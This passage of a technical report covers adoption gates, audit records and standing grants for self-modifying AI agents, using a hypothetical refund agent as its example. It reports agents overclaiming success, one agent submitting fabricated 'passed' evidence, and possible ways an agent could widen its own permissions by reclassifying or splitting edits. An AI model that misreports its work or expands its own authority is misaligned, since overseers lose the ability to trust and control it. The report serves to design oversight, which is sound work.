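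## Reviewability: the record that lets someone check the decision later

An adoption decision is *reviewable* if a person who was not present can reconstruct it from stored records and check whether the evidence justified it. This matters because an operator may learn only months after an adoption that a verifier was wrong. Someone then has to go back to the evidence the gate had at the time to find out which decisions relied on that verifier.

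A decision can be reviewable even if nobody has reviewed it. A manager who watches a demonstration of the refund agent and approves the edit has reviewed the decision, but if the manager keeps no record, nobody else can check it.

Reviewability is a weaker requirement than exact reproducibility, which means that rerunning the agent gives the same output. Agents give different outputs even under identical settings, but a reviewer can still read the record of what the agent did during the test without repeating it.

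The agent's explanation can't replace the record. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench. The models claimed success 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than their work passed the official tests. Sometimes an agent also invents evidence. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a program that checks every change to a software project before saving it. During development, an agent submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. An agent's explanation is still worth storing because it helps a reviewer know what to look for, but the reviewer has to check it against the runs.

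### What each part of the record is for

| Item | Question it answers | What a reviewer cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | What did the gate adopt? | Whether the version in use is the one the gate tested |
| Baseline identifier | Better than what? | Whether the gain came from a weak or outdated comparison |
| Declared scope | Where should the result hold? | Whether the agent later used the change outside it |
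| Task inputs | What did both versions have to do? | Whether the tasks were new, typical and the same for both |
| Full runs | What did the agent do? | Whether a pass came from good work or a shortcut |
| Raw verifier outputs | How did each run score? | Which tasks the change repaired and which it broke |
| Rule and thresholds, fixed beforehand | What result would have been enough? | Whether someone lowered the bar after seeing the scores |
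| Failed attempts | How many candidates had a chance to pass? | Whether the gate used the right error level |
| Decision | What did the gate conclude, and when? | Whether the gate followed its rule |
| Version to restore | What can the operator go back to? | Whether the old version still runs and still does better |

A published result shows how much it can matter when the record lacks results for individual tasks. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent revises its tools, skills and other components while it works. The paper reports that the system solved 600 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro with these revisions and 578 without them. The runs took place on a separate machine, and the results for individual tasks were not available for the analysis. If both runs covered the same tasks, the revisions could have done anything from repairing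 22 tasks and breaking none to repairing 153 and breaking 131. The paired test described earlier gives a p-value of about one in four million in the first case and 0.11 in the second. The paper rightly does not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

They also could not confirm which settings the runs used, only which settings the configuration files specified. These can differ, for example when a service sends requests to a fallback model. The record should therefore contain the settings each run actually used. AgentEvolver can supply these because it stores the model, settings, messages and tool descriptions of each request before sending it.

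An old instruction is easy to restore, but an old tool may depend on a software package that has since changed. The record should therefore include the dependencies of the version to restore as well as its text, and the gate should test the restoration before it adopts the candidate.

### Tying evidence to the version that ran

A record can contain all ten items and still mislead if the test results belong to another version. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules to prevent this in software, firmware and circuit-board design. Each result identifies what was tested by its kind (such as a code commit or a firmware image), a reference such as its name, and a *content digest*, which is a short string computed from a file's contents by a fixed formula. Changing one character changes the digest, and with a modern formula, no practical way is known to produce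 a different file with the same digest. If the digest of the file in use matches the one stored with the test results, the gate tested that file.

The gate also fixes the acceptance criteria, risk level and policy before testing starts. An agent may propose new criteria for later cycles, but it can't change the current ones after a failed test.

A digest does not show who produced a result. A *digital signature* does, because only the holder of a secret key can create it, while others can check it. But a program can sign a result that is irrelevant or wrong. Koch therefore limits what each source of evidence may establish:

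trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties the source is allowed to establish.

A software test cannot show that a person with authority approved a release. For the refund agent, the payment service could show who was paid and how much, but not whether the customer was entitled to the refund. If one source reports a pass and another reports a failure on the same claim, the gate must not accept the pass and ignore the failure.

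Each result also lists the changes that would void it, such as a new model, tool, policy or dataset. After any change, the gate marks the result as unchanged, in need of retesting, stale or unknown. The gate may reuse a result only if it is marked unchanged and its dependency list is complete. Li and colleagues similarly count a result as fresh only while its digest matches the current versions of the artifact, input, validator and environment. Marking incomplete information as "unknown" is important for agents that use a hosted model. The refund shop cannot compute a digest of its provider's weights, so it cannot confirm that the model is unchanged.

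Just before the change takes effect, Koch's gate checks the digests and permissions again, in case something has changed since the test. The gate also writes a *gate receipt* that lists the exact version, the policy, the evidence it accepted and rejected, any exceptions, and the reasons for the decision. If the operator waives a requirement, the receipt records it as "waived", not "pass". Only software tests on prepared scenarios support this design so far, and its effect on real errors is unknown.

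Digests can also protect the order of entries in a log. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, describe a system that records the work of coding agents in a *hash chain*. With e_i for an entry and H for the digest formula, each entry's digest is

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i).

Changing an old entry therefore changes every later digest. When the researchers altered one entry in the middle of a real log, the check detected it. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the chain, so the gate should regularly copy the latest digest to a place the agent cannot write to. The chain also cannot reveal a test that nobody recorded. If the gate records each attempt and its threshold before the first run, anyone who discards a failure leaves behind an entry with no result.

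None of this helps if the agent supplies the evidence itself. After the fabrication, Gorinevski added three defences to Nidus. It accepts evidence only from registered sources, its server computes the digest of the test files, and a single operation runs the tests and stores the result. A dishonest test runner could still defeat all three.

### What AgentEvolver and HarnessX keep

AgentEvolver gives every component a name and version number, archives its exact contents, and prevents the same number from being reused for different contents. The agent can record a decision to keep a candidate only if the evaluated version matches the active, archived version and every test case passes. Each case must also refer to calls that the system executed.

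A matching version number does not always show that a change took effect. While building a website called ARKBOUND, AgentEvolver tested a revised agent whose new instructions had no effect on the running agent, and it rolled the revision back. For instructions, the record should therefore include digests of both the file on disk and the text the model received. The record may also fail to match the running agent after a rollback decision, because AgentEvolver records the decision and restores the old version in separate operations. A reviewer therefore has to check which version was active afterwards.

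The main weakness is that the same agent proposes the change, chooses the comparison and judges the result. The system checks that the cited calls took place, but not whether they were a fair test.

*HarnessX* requires each candidate to include a *change manifest* that lists the edited components, the intended effect, and the tasks the edit should improve or might harm. The gate rejects an incomplete manifest before it checks for regressions, and it archives every rejected candidate with the reason. The model writes its predictions before the test, so a reviewer can compare them with the results. If an edit was meant to fix spreadsheet tasks but improved only web searches, the reviewer has reason to suspect luck.

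The archived reasons may not cover every check, because the gate stops at the first one a candidate fails. A candidate rejected for its manifest may therefore have no regression result. Such a candidate does not count as a failed attempt at the statistical test.

AgentEvolver also keeps its failed candidates, so the two designs differ mainly in what they guarantee about the successful ones. AgentEvolver's record links the evidence to a version, while the manifest links the result to a prediction. A gate can require both with little extra effort.

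### How often the evidence is missing

Khan and K S measured how often coding agents leave evidence of a check in ordinary work. They used every available transcript of the coding agent in VS Code Copilot on the first author's computer, 45 sessions from April to October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. Of 2,336 episodes, 893 included a code edit.

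An episode counted as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last code edit. The researchers accepted many kinds of check, including tests, builds, running the changed program and opening the page in a browser. A set of rules classified the episodes, and the first author compared random samples of 30 with the recorded actions. The first version of the rules labelled 42.1% of episodes unverified, but a third of the sampled labels were wrong, partly because the rules did not recognise some checks. The fourth version gave 25.1%. In its samples, 83.3% of the "unverified" labels and 96.7% of the "verified" labels were correct, so the corrected estimate is

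0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234,

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. About one in four code-editing episodes therefore ended without a check. Agents also marked 322 items on their to-do lists as completed after making edits, and 57.8% of those had no check between the edit and the completion.

These figures come from one developer and one product. The prototype detects only whether a check ran, not whether it passed, and checks the developer made by hand left no trace in the transcripts. The study is best read as evidence that the gap exists and is not small.

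The audit shows why a record needs to include full runs. The rules had misclassified a command that copied a script to another machine as one that ran it. The first author found the error only by reading the raw sequence of actions and says the overall rates would not have revealed it. Of the 3,548 requested edits in the logs, 40 never succeeded, so a record of requests alone would include changes that never happened.

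Recording evidence is of little use if someone can remove it unnoticed. Nidus keeps a project's requirements, design and rules in one document, and Gorinevski tested it by trying to remove 49 elements from a test copy. The rules caught 32 of the removals:

| Element removed | Removals caught |
|---|---|
| Links between requirements and design | 11 of 11 |
| Components | 6 of 6 |
| Design elements | 6 of 6 |
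| Requirements | 9 of 11 |
| Connections between components | 0 of 5 |
| Rules | 0 of 10 |

No rule covered the removal of connections, and Gorinevski has since added one. The working system has a setting that protects rules from deletion, but the test copy lacked it. That gap would have been the most serious, because anyone who can delete a rule can then delete whatever it protected. The results come from a single organisation testing its own system, so the catch rate of 65% is weak evidence about other tools. But the method would work well for adoption records. An operator could delete one item at a time from a copy of a record and check that the gate refuses to adopt the change.

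### A record for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's gate adopts version 15 of the refund instruction, the repaired edit that asks the customer which order they mean. A complete record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Full text and digest of version 15 |
| Baseline identifier | Version 14 and its digest; same dated model, settings and limits; runs of both versions alternated over three days |
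| Declared scope | The declaration given earlier, ending after 90 days |
| Task inputs | 200 new requests, with the order data and original charges |
| Full runs | 400 transcripts, including every tool call and payment |
| Raw verifier outputs | 400 verdicts, with the refund the verifier expected and the verifier's version |
| Rule fixed beforehand | Paired test at 0.0042, the level for the third attempt under a lifetime budget of 0.05; entered before the first run |
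| Failed attempts | Two earlier candidates, with their results |
| Decision | Adopt: 155 tasks solved against 140; 20 solved only by version 15, 5 only by version 14; p = 0.0020 |
| Version to restore | Version 14, tested after a trial restoration |

Two months later, a reviewer audits this decision and finds that the gate followed its rule. The digests match, the verdicts give the stated p-value, and the log shows two earlier attempts.

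The reviewer then reads some of the runs. In one, the agent refunded $40 to a customer who had paid $32 with a discount code. The order search shows the list price when the agent searches by e-mail address, but the price paid when it searches by order number. The verifier had taken the expected refund from the agent's last search, so it passed the overpayment.

The reviewer corrects the verifier to use the original charge and reruns it on all 400 stored runs. Version 14's verdicts stay the same, but version 15 now fails 11 of the 20 tasks that only it had solved. It also fails 6 tasks that both versions had passed, because it sometimes searched by e-mail even when the order number was correct. That leaves 9 tasks solved only by version 15 and 11 solved only by version 14, which gives p = 0.75.

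The evidence therefore did not justify the adoption, but this alone does not prove the adoption was false, since version 15 could still be slightly better. Because the record contains both versions, the shop can run them on 600 new tasks with the corrected verifier. Version 15 solves 18 tasks that version 14 fails, and version 14 solves 42 that version 15 fails. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to version 14 would have a probability of 0.0013. Version 15 is almost certainly worse, which would make the adoption false.

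The shop can now restore version 14, but it also has to retest every later change that used version 15 as its baseline and every adoption that relied on the faulty verifier. It can find these by searching the records, which name the baseline and verifier used. If the gate had stored only the scores and the decision, the reviewer would have found nothing wrong.

### Varying runs, private data, storage and unread records

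A replay that reruns the agent may disagree with the record, because agents vary. Recomputing the decision from stored verdicts should give exactly the same answer, and so should rerunning a verifier program on stored outputs, as long as the program doesn't depend on anything outside the record. If the verifier is a judge model, its verdicts may vary too, so the reviewer can run it several times and treat the verdicts that change as uncertain.

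Only rerunning the agent reintroduces its run-to-run variation, so the reviewer should compare the overall difference between the versions rather than individual tasks. Even a sound adoption will often show a smaller gain the second time because of regression to the mean. Rerunning an agent that affects the outside world also requires a simulated environment. Otherwise, the refund agent would pay the same customers again.

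Keeping enough detail for review can compromise privacy. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. The agents had often repeated these strings in their own messages and commands. Soei's log contains none because it stores no message or file content, but without that content a reviewer cannot rescore the work. Khan and K S did not release their corpus because it contains secrets, so outsiders cannot check the classifications against the original sessions.

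A gate can remove passwords before storage and replace each customer's name with the same placeholder throughout. Where the verdict depends on personal details, it can encrypt the original inputs, restrict who may read them, and put only digests in the shared record. A plain digest of an e-mail address gives little protection, because anyone can compute digests for a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before computing the digest prevents this. If the shop later has to delete a customer's data, the record should list the tasks that nobody can check any more. Using invented customers in the tasks avoids most of these problems, though they may be less typical than real ones.

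Storage costs money, but text takes little space. One round of HarnessX on the 103 GAIA questions, with two attempts each, produces about 10 million tokens of raw records, or about 40 megabytes at roughly four characters per token. Five months of transcripts in the Soei study came to about 73 megabytes. Screenshots and copies of whole test environments take far more, but a system that identifies files by digest can store identical ones once. Cutting every log to a fixed length would remove data from the longest ones. In the Soei study, a limit of 2 MiB per session would have lost 48.1% of the data, all of it from the six longest transcripts. It seems better to keep everything for adopted changes. For rejected ones, the candidate, the verdicts and a sample of full runs may be enough. The operator should keep the record at least as long as the change, or any later version built on it, remains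 in use.

The most serious objection is that nobody may ever read these records. Programs can partly review every decision by checking that the record is complete, the digests match and the arithmetic is right. When someone corrects a verifier, a program can also apply the corrected version to all stored runs and list the decisions that would change. Nidus includes a similar tool that tests a proposed rule against past states of the project.

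People can then audit a random sample of decisions. They have to choose the sample after the decisions are made, so that neither the agent nor the gate can treat audited cases differently. If 5% of adoptions are unjustified and a reviewer recognises every one, 20 audits have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 59 have a 95% chance. If the reviewer notices only half of them, reaching 95% takes 119 audits. Khan and K S propose sampled audits for teams of agents that work without step-by-step approval, but did not test the proposal.

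For the refund agent, the shop could audit every edit that affects payments and a sample of the rest. It also has to decide how soon to audit, because a false adoption continues to cause harm until someone finds it. If the shop first audits two months after adopting an edit that causes overpayments, it will already have overpaid refunds for two months.

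## Standing grants: permission given in advance, and its limits

Suppose the refund agent proposes raising its own payment limit from $50 to $200, and in tests the edited agent resolves more requests, breaks no protected case and makes no wrong payments. The gate still should not adopt the edit unless someone with authority over the shop's money has agreed to changes of this kind. A *standing grant* is permission given in advance to adopt a class of changes without asking each time.

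A test result describes what an edit does, but even a good result doesn't authorize the change. Authorization comes from a grant, which records that someone entitled to accept the risk remaining after testing has accepted it. A grant doesn't improve the edit, so version 15 would have overpaid just as many customers even if the shop had permitted edits like it in advance.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, build a theory of software organizations on the principle that agents can produce any quantity of candidates and evidence without gaining authority to accept the remaining risk. They have not yet tested the theory, but the principle still gives a usable rule. A gate may adopt a change only if the evidence passes and a current grant covers the change.

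### The argument for automatic adoption

The case for letting a gate act on a standing grant has three premises:

1. Changes arrive faster than people can review them.
2. Measured results predict how a change will perform within its declared scope.
3. The system catches and undoes bad changes before they do much harm.

If all three hold for a class of changes, asking a person about each change delays the good ones and adds little safety. They can hold for one class but not another, so the argument can justify a standing grant for edits to wording but not for edits to payment rules.

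### Whether people can keep up

The best figures on the volume of changes come from the AI company Anthropic. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post Anthropic published in October 2026, describes how the company's Claude Code team reviews changes to that coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Changes merged into the company's shared code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. If people spent five minutes reviewing each change, 30,000 changes a day would take 2,500 hours, the work of more than 300 full-time reviewers.

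People who can't keep up with reviews tend to approve changes without reading them closely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) were skimmed rather than read carefully. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that half of developers don't check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. So the realistic alternative to automatic adoption is often human approval with little scrutiny.

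*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes how people who have to confirm every action, whatever its consequences, eventually grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. A narrow, carefully considered grant is safer than a broad one given out of fatigue.

One objection is that the large number of changes is itself a choice. *Anthropic представила инструмент Claude Ship для проверки ИИ-кода и повышения продуктивности*, a Russian news report, describes an analysis of more than 300 million work records from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks software teams. The analysis found that AI tools noticeably increased the amount of code, the time spent on review and the share of pull requests that needed rework, but hardly affected the final output. If that is right, many of the extra changes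 weren't worth making, and the better remedy is to propose fewer.

The open-source compiler project LLVM requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated material themselves before they ask anyone else to look at it, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*. The rule protects reviewers' time by making the person who wants the change review it first.

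The strength of the premise depends on the agent. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues studied proposed an average of 144 rules per run, which is a lot for one operator to review. A shop whose refund agent proposes a dozen edits a month can review them all.

### Whether test results predict performance

Earlier sections described many ways a good score can fail to predict good work. Automatic adoption adds another when the agent writes both the change and its tests. If an agent overlooks that a list can be empty, it may write a repair that works only for non-empty lists and then a test that tries only those.

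In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the quality of such tests matters. One agent writes a test from the description of a software fault, without seeing any repair. A program confirms that the test fails on the faulty code, then freezes the test. Another agent writes the repair and revises it up to five times, stopping once it passes the frozen test. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair agent running on a Qwen model solved 61.2% of the problems without any such test, 57.3% with tests written by the same Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

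Bad tests were therefore worse than none, even with separate authors. Only 22.2% of the untrained Qwen agent's tests both failed on the faulty code and passed on the official repair. Training raised this to 62.2%, so more than a third of the tests still fell short of that standard. The experiment covers repairs to single tasks, so it bears only indirectly on lasting changes to an agent. But a gate that relied on the untrained agent's tests would mostly enforce the wrong requirement.

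Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to evidence from live use. From June to September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later had to revert fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

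Even if these figures are accurate, they are weaker evidence than they seem. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes rose by 20%. If the additional changes were all too trivial for anyone to revert, doubling the total would by itself halve the reverted share. A breakdown by risk would settle whether review improved or the changes got easier. People on that team also still approve the riskier changes, so the figures don't measure how those changes would fare without human approval.

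An operator can test this premise before relying on it. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an observe-only mode in Anthropic's product for automatic approval, and Anthropic recommends that most customers start there. The shop could likewise have its gate record decisions without acting on them while staff decide every case. If staff read carefully and agree with about 300 of the gate's approvals in a row, the shop could be 95% confident that staff would refuse fewer than 1% of the gate's approvals.

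### Whether bad changes are caught in time: a gate against rollback

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested whether a system that can quickly undo a bad change needs little evidence before adopting it. They used a simulated two-armed robot that has to put a peg into a hole. The robot's skills are neural networks, and the system retrained them over 13 rounds, producing a new candidate version in each. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the candidate with a version damaged by adding random noise to its weights. They ran each of three policies from four random seeds, so each policy was tested on twelve damaged versions.

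One policy adopts every candidate. The gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on 30 new held-out episodes each, and adopts the candidate if its average reward is no more than 10% below the incumbent's. The rollback policy also adopts every candidate, but restores the previous version if the reward in use falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Policy | Damaged versions stopped or reversed | Average loss of reward when damage arrived | Cost |
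|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | none |
| Gate | 12 of 12 | none | 60 extra episodes per round; rejected 22.5% of undamaged candidates |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | no false alarms |

Qin and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the gate's perfect score. They had calibrated the noise so that the damage would clearly exceed the gate's 10% limit, and the measured losses were 16.0% to 36.4%, so a catch rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. The rejection rate for undamaged candidates is more informative, and it was 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% for the four seeds. Nobody knows how many of those rejections were mistakes, because ordinary retraining can also make a skill worse.

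All three of rollback's misses came from one seed. The detector measured those losses at 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% tolerance. The twelve cases therefore amount to four independent runs, three of which went well. Where rollback worked, it saved little time, because reward took about one round to recover, much the same as when the system adopted everything and kept training.

Both rules also allow slow decline. Suppose each round makes the robot 5% worse. The median of the last three rounds is then the reward from two rounds earlier, so the detector measures a fall of about 10% each round and never triggers. After twelve rounds the robot earns 54% of its original reward. The gate compares each candidate with the incumbent, so it would usually allow the same decline, another case of bio-creep.

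The experiment supports using rollback behind a gate and not instead of one. A gate examines a candidate before it has done any work, whereas a rollback detector needs the damage to happen before it can measure it. For an agent that acts on the world, how much damage is a matter of arithmetic:

largest loss = refunds per day × share the new version handles × largest loss per refund × days until restoration.

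If the shop pays 200 refunds a day of up to $50 each and takes a week to notice a fault, a bad edit could cost it up to $70,000. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* objects to changing agents while they run because a bad automatic update can reach every copy in production at once. AWS recommends testing changes offline and then releasing them gradually.

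Sending only 5% of refunds to the new version cuts the largest loss to $3,500, but it also reduces the evidence to 70 refunds a week. A fault that affects 2% of refunds has a 24% chance of not appearing in that week, so a small release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed but will not reliably reveal them.

### What a grant has to limit

A useful grant says more than "the agent may improve itself". The table gives a possible grant for the refund instruction.

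| Limit | Term in the grant | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Class of artifact | The refund instruction only | A permission for text spreading to tools or code |
| Declared scope | The tested model, tools and types of request | Use on requests that nobody tested |
| Risk | Refunds up to $50, and $1,000 in total during a trial | A loss larger than the shop agreed to risk |
| Number of changes | One trial at a time, three adoptions a month | Changes accumulating faster than anyone can audit them |
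| Error budget | 0.05 for the whole series, with failed attempts counted | Adoption of useless edits through repeated luck |
| Expiry | 90 days | Permission outliving the reasons for it |
| Revocation | Either of two named managers, effective at once | A bad series continuing while its owner is away |
| No self-widening | No edits to the grant, the gate or the rules that classify changes | The agent removing the other limits |

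The ban on an agent widening its own grant has to cover more than the file that holds the grant. If the gate relies on the agent's description to classify an edit as "wording only", the agent can widen the grant by describing its edits differently. It could also split one risky change into several that each look harmless. The gate should therefore classify edits by what they affect, and evaluate each new edit together with the others adopted under the same grant.

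The grant needs a limit on the number of changes as well as an error budget, because the agent could adopt twenty changes in one night without exceeding the budget and still become something nobody at the shop understands.

### Checking permission at the moment of use

A gate might check the grant when an agent starts a round of improvement and adopt the result two days later. In between, a manager may have revoked the grant or the shop may have changed its refund policy. Bucci and colleagues argue that a system must evaluate authority when it acts, because the authority it checked earlier may no longer exist. They use the term "standing grant" only for a delegation with no defined end, which is the kind to avoid. They also consider an end date insufficient on its own, because a grant should stop as soon as the reasons for it stop, and expiry only limits how long an outdated grant can do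 harm.

Koch's gate already rechecks permissions just before a change takes effect. If the recheck and the adoption happen in the same operation, a revocation cannot arrive between them. The check also has to cover the exact candidate. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed permissions and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. Using one signature to cover both fixed the vulnerability.

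If the gate cannot reach the record of grants, it should adopt nothing. Bucci and colleagues recommend refusal as the general default but allow exceptions such as emergency access. Adoption rarely needs an exception, because the current version keeps working and refusal only delays the change.

They also ask whether the person who gave a grant can still change or withdraw it. If the manager who signed the refund grant has left the shop and nobody took over, the grant may still be formally valid even though no one can stop it. Naming two managers, and suspending the grant when neither is available, would deal with this.

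The grant should also state what happens to already adopted changes after it ends. If the grant expires normally, they can stay in place as long as the evidence for them remains valid. If a manager revokes the grant because the verifier was faulty, the agent should stop using those changes until someone has retested them.

### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

A self-modifying agent can turn into several agents. Suppose the refund agent has permission to spend $1,000 during a trial and produces two successors, each better at certain requests. A gate that checks them separately will adopt both, because each stays within $1,000. The shop then has $2,000 at risk, although nobody decided to double the amount.

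Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a protocol that treats authority as something an agent can pass on or divide but never copy. A ledger outside the agents' control records every *generation*, meaning one version during one period of service, with its own number and a single parent. For each resource, the ledger enforces

amount already spent + unspent allowances of all active generations ≤ original grant.

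If the first agent has spent $300, its successors can share at most the remaining $700, perhaps $400 for one and $300 for the other. Non-monetary permissions need similar care. If one successor may read customer data and the other may send e-mail outside the shop, together they could leak the data. The protocol therefore requires a single generation to hold permission for the complete action.

A single transaction retires the old version and activates the new one. If the system crashes, exactly one version is active, so the two can never both make payments. Activation also requires a certificate from someone the candidate's controllers do not control, which prevents an agent from setting up a second agent to approve its work.

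A rollback restores an earlier version's content but not its authority. If the shop goes back to version 14, the ledger registers a new generation with version 14's text. That generation needs new approval and gets only the money that remains, and any permission the shop has since revoked stays revoked. Otherwise, an agent could refill its budget by reverting to an earlier version.

Revoking an agent's authority also revokes that of all its descendants. The ledger blocks each descendant's next protected action, so it does not need to find them, and the revocation applies even to a descendant that was offline at the time. A good descendant can return to service only with a new grant from outside the family.

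Zhu and Wang prove these properties under ten assumptions, including that every protected action passes through the ledger and that the system registers every descendant. Their prototype returned the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases through two interfaces, and again when they attached it to a modified editing tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The prototype doesn't yet authenticate the sender of its commands, so it isn't ready to protect real money. The ledger also can't verify the quality of the test behind a certificate.

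The gate's error budget should follow the same accounting. If two copies each start with a budget of 0.05, the chance that at least one makes a false adoption can be as high as 10%. A rollback must not reset the count of attempts.

### Permission in advance under US and EU law

Regulators have already written rules for permission of this kind. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes that the plan describes without a new submission for each. (The 2019 proposal behind the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon was an early version of this idea.)

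Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, final since December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for modifying a device should have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and deploying them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself, including to widen it.

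The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a similar effect through its definition of "substantial modification". A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and must pass it again after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

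The two laws differ most in who gives permission. In the US, the FDA reviews the plan. Under Article 43(2) of the EU Act, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses carry out the assessment themselves. The company that wants to make the changes therefore decides at first whether its own plan is adequate, though authorities can examine the documentation later.

Neither model fits well when an agent can rewrite itself freely. Unlike a plan to retrain a classifier on new data with fixed acceptance criteria, a plan that lets the agent make any edit that raises its score specifies almost nothing about the change in advance. An operator who wanted to rely on such a plan would have to limit it to classes of edits whose effects someone can describe beforehand.

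The US rules are in force, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside both the US and EU rules, but the shop can still use them as models.

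### What current systems permit

In NanoClaw, a program that runs agents in isolated containers, whether a change needs approval depends on the type of artifact. An agent can freely edit its own memory and standing instructions, but it must ask an administrator before installing a software package for lasting use or connecting a server that offers new tools. If the system has no administrator it can ask, the request fails at once. The agent can install a package for a single session without asking, which fits the distinction between provisional use and adoption.

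Protecting packages and tools is sensible, since an agent under an attacker's influence would probably request new capabilities. But allowing other edits without approval amounts to an unlimited standing grant. These edits leave no approval trail, and the folder that holds them keeps no version history, so an operator can undo one only by editing the file or restoring a backup. The experiments in earlier sections showed that instructions can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new tool can.

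*MOSS* (2026) describes a stricter design for an agent that rewrites its own source code. A coding agent writes the change, and temporary copies of the system test it by replaying a batch of earlier work. The system then stops and notifies the user, who can inspect the plans, code differences and test scores. The new version replaces the old one only after the user agrees, and the system rolls back automatically if a later health check fails. In one cycle, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. Four tasks are weak evidence for a decision, and the health check can show that the program is running but not that its work is correct, so the design depends heavily on how carefully the user reviews the change.

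Anthropic has moved from human approval of every change towards standing grants. It wrote in an earlier post that its review system would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". By November 2026 it was selling Claude Ship, whose approval agent can approve routine changes under a policy the customer writes. The Tech Portal notes that if the customer also turns on automatic merging, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it. ITPro quotes Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

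The Claude Code team's own rule, as @IT summarizes it, has three levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind an off switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as the updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

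One classifier assigns the level, and another can require human review even when the level doesn't. Changes to certain parts of the code always require human review. Before merging a change, the system reruns every check on the latest shared code, which can catch two changes that pass separately but fail together. Anthropic's staff usually get new features before the public does, and the team can switch a feature off without releasing new software.

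System prompts are in the medium group. Claude Code is the harness in which Claude works, so a system prompt that Claude writes for it is close to self-modification, and the team still wants a person involved. Most of the changes that don't need a person would do little harm if they failed, or would be easy to reverse.

Help Net Security reports that Claude Ship's standing grant, its approval policy, is a file in the same repository as the code. If the policy let the agent approve changes to that file, the agent could widen its own permission through the normal procedure. The policy should send such changes to a person, and a setting outside the repository's files should enforce this. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to have the code host require approval from a designated code owner.

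### More evidence for more risk

The shop can combine such levels with the tests from earlier sections. Each row of this table adds to the evidence in the row above it.

| Change | Plausible harm | Evidence required | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or tone | An awkward reply | No loss beyond the margin on protected cases and required refusals | Standing grant, ten a month |
| How the agent looks up orders | A customer sees someone else's order | A confirmed improvement, and separate privacy tests | Standing grant, three a month, starting with 5% of requests |
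| Refund rules below $50 | Payments the shop cannot recover | A lifetime error budget, and 300 relevant runs without a wrongful payment | Standing grant, one trial at a time with a $1,000 cap, and an audit of each edit |
| Payment limit, new tools, verifier, gate or the grant itself | Loss of the limits on everything else | All of this, for a person to weigh | A person decides each time |

The amount of evidence required rises with risk only up to a point. The bottom row requires a person to decide, because no number of test runs can settle how much money the shop is willing to risk or who may rewrite the rules for later changes.

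Whoever sets the limits should also check that the limits let good work through. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer that blocked dangerous movements by their robot. On the five tasks with a single arm, it removed 98% to 100% of the violations, mostly by cancelling whole movements, and the robot completed no tasks. The layer looked nearly perfect because their test counted only violations. By the same measure, a grant that rejects every refund edit would look equally safe.

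### A memory note that grants a permission

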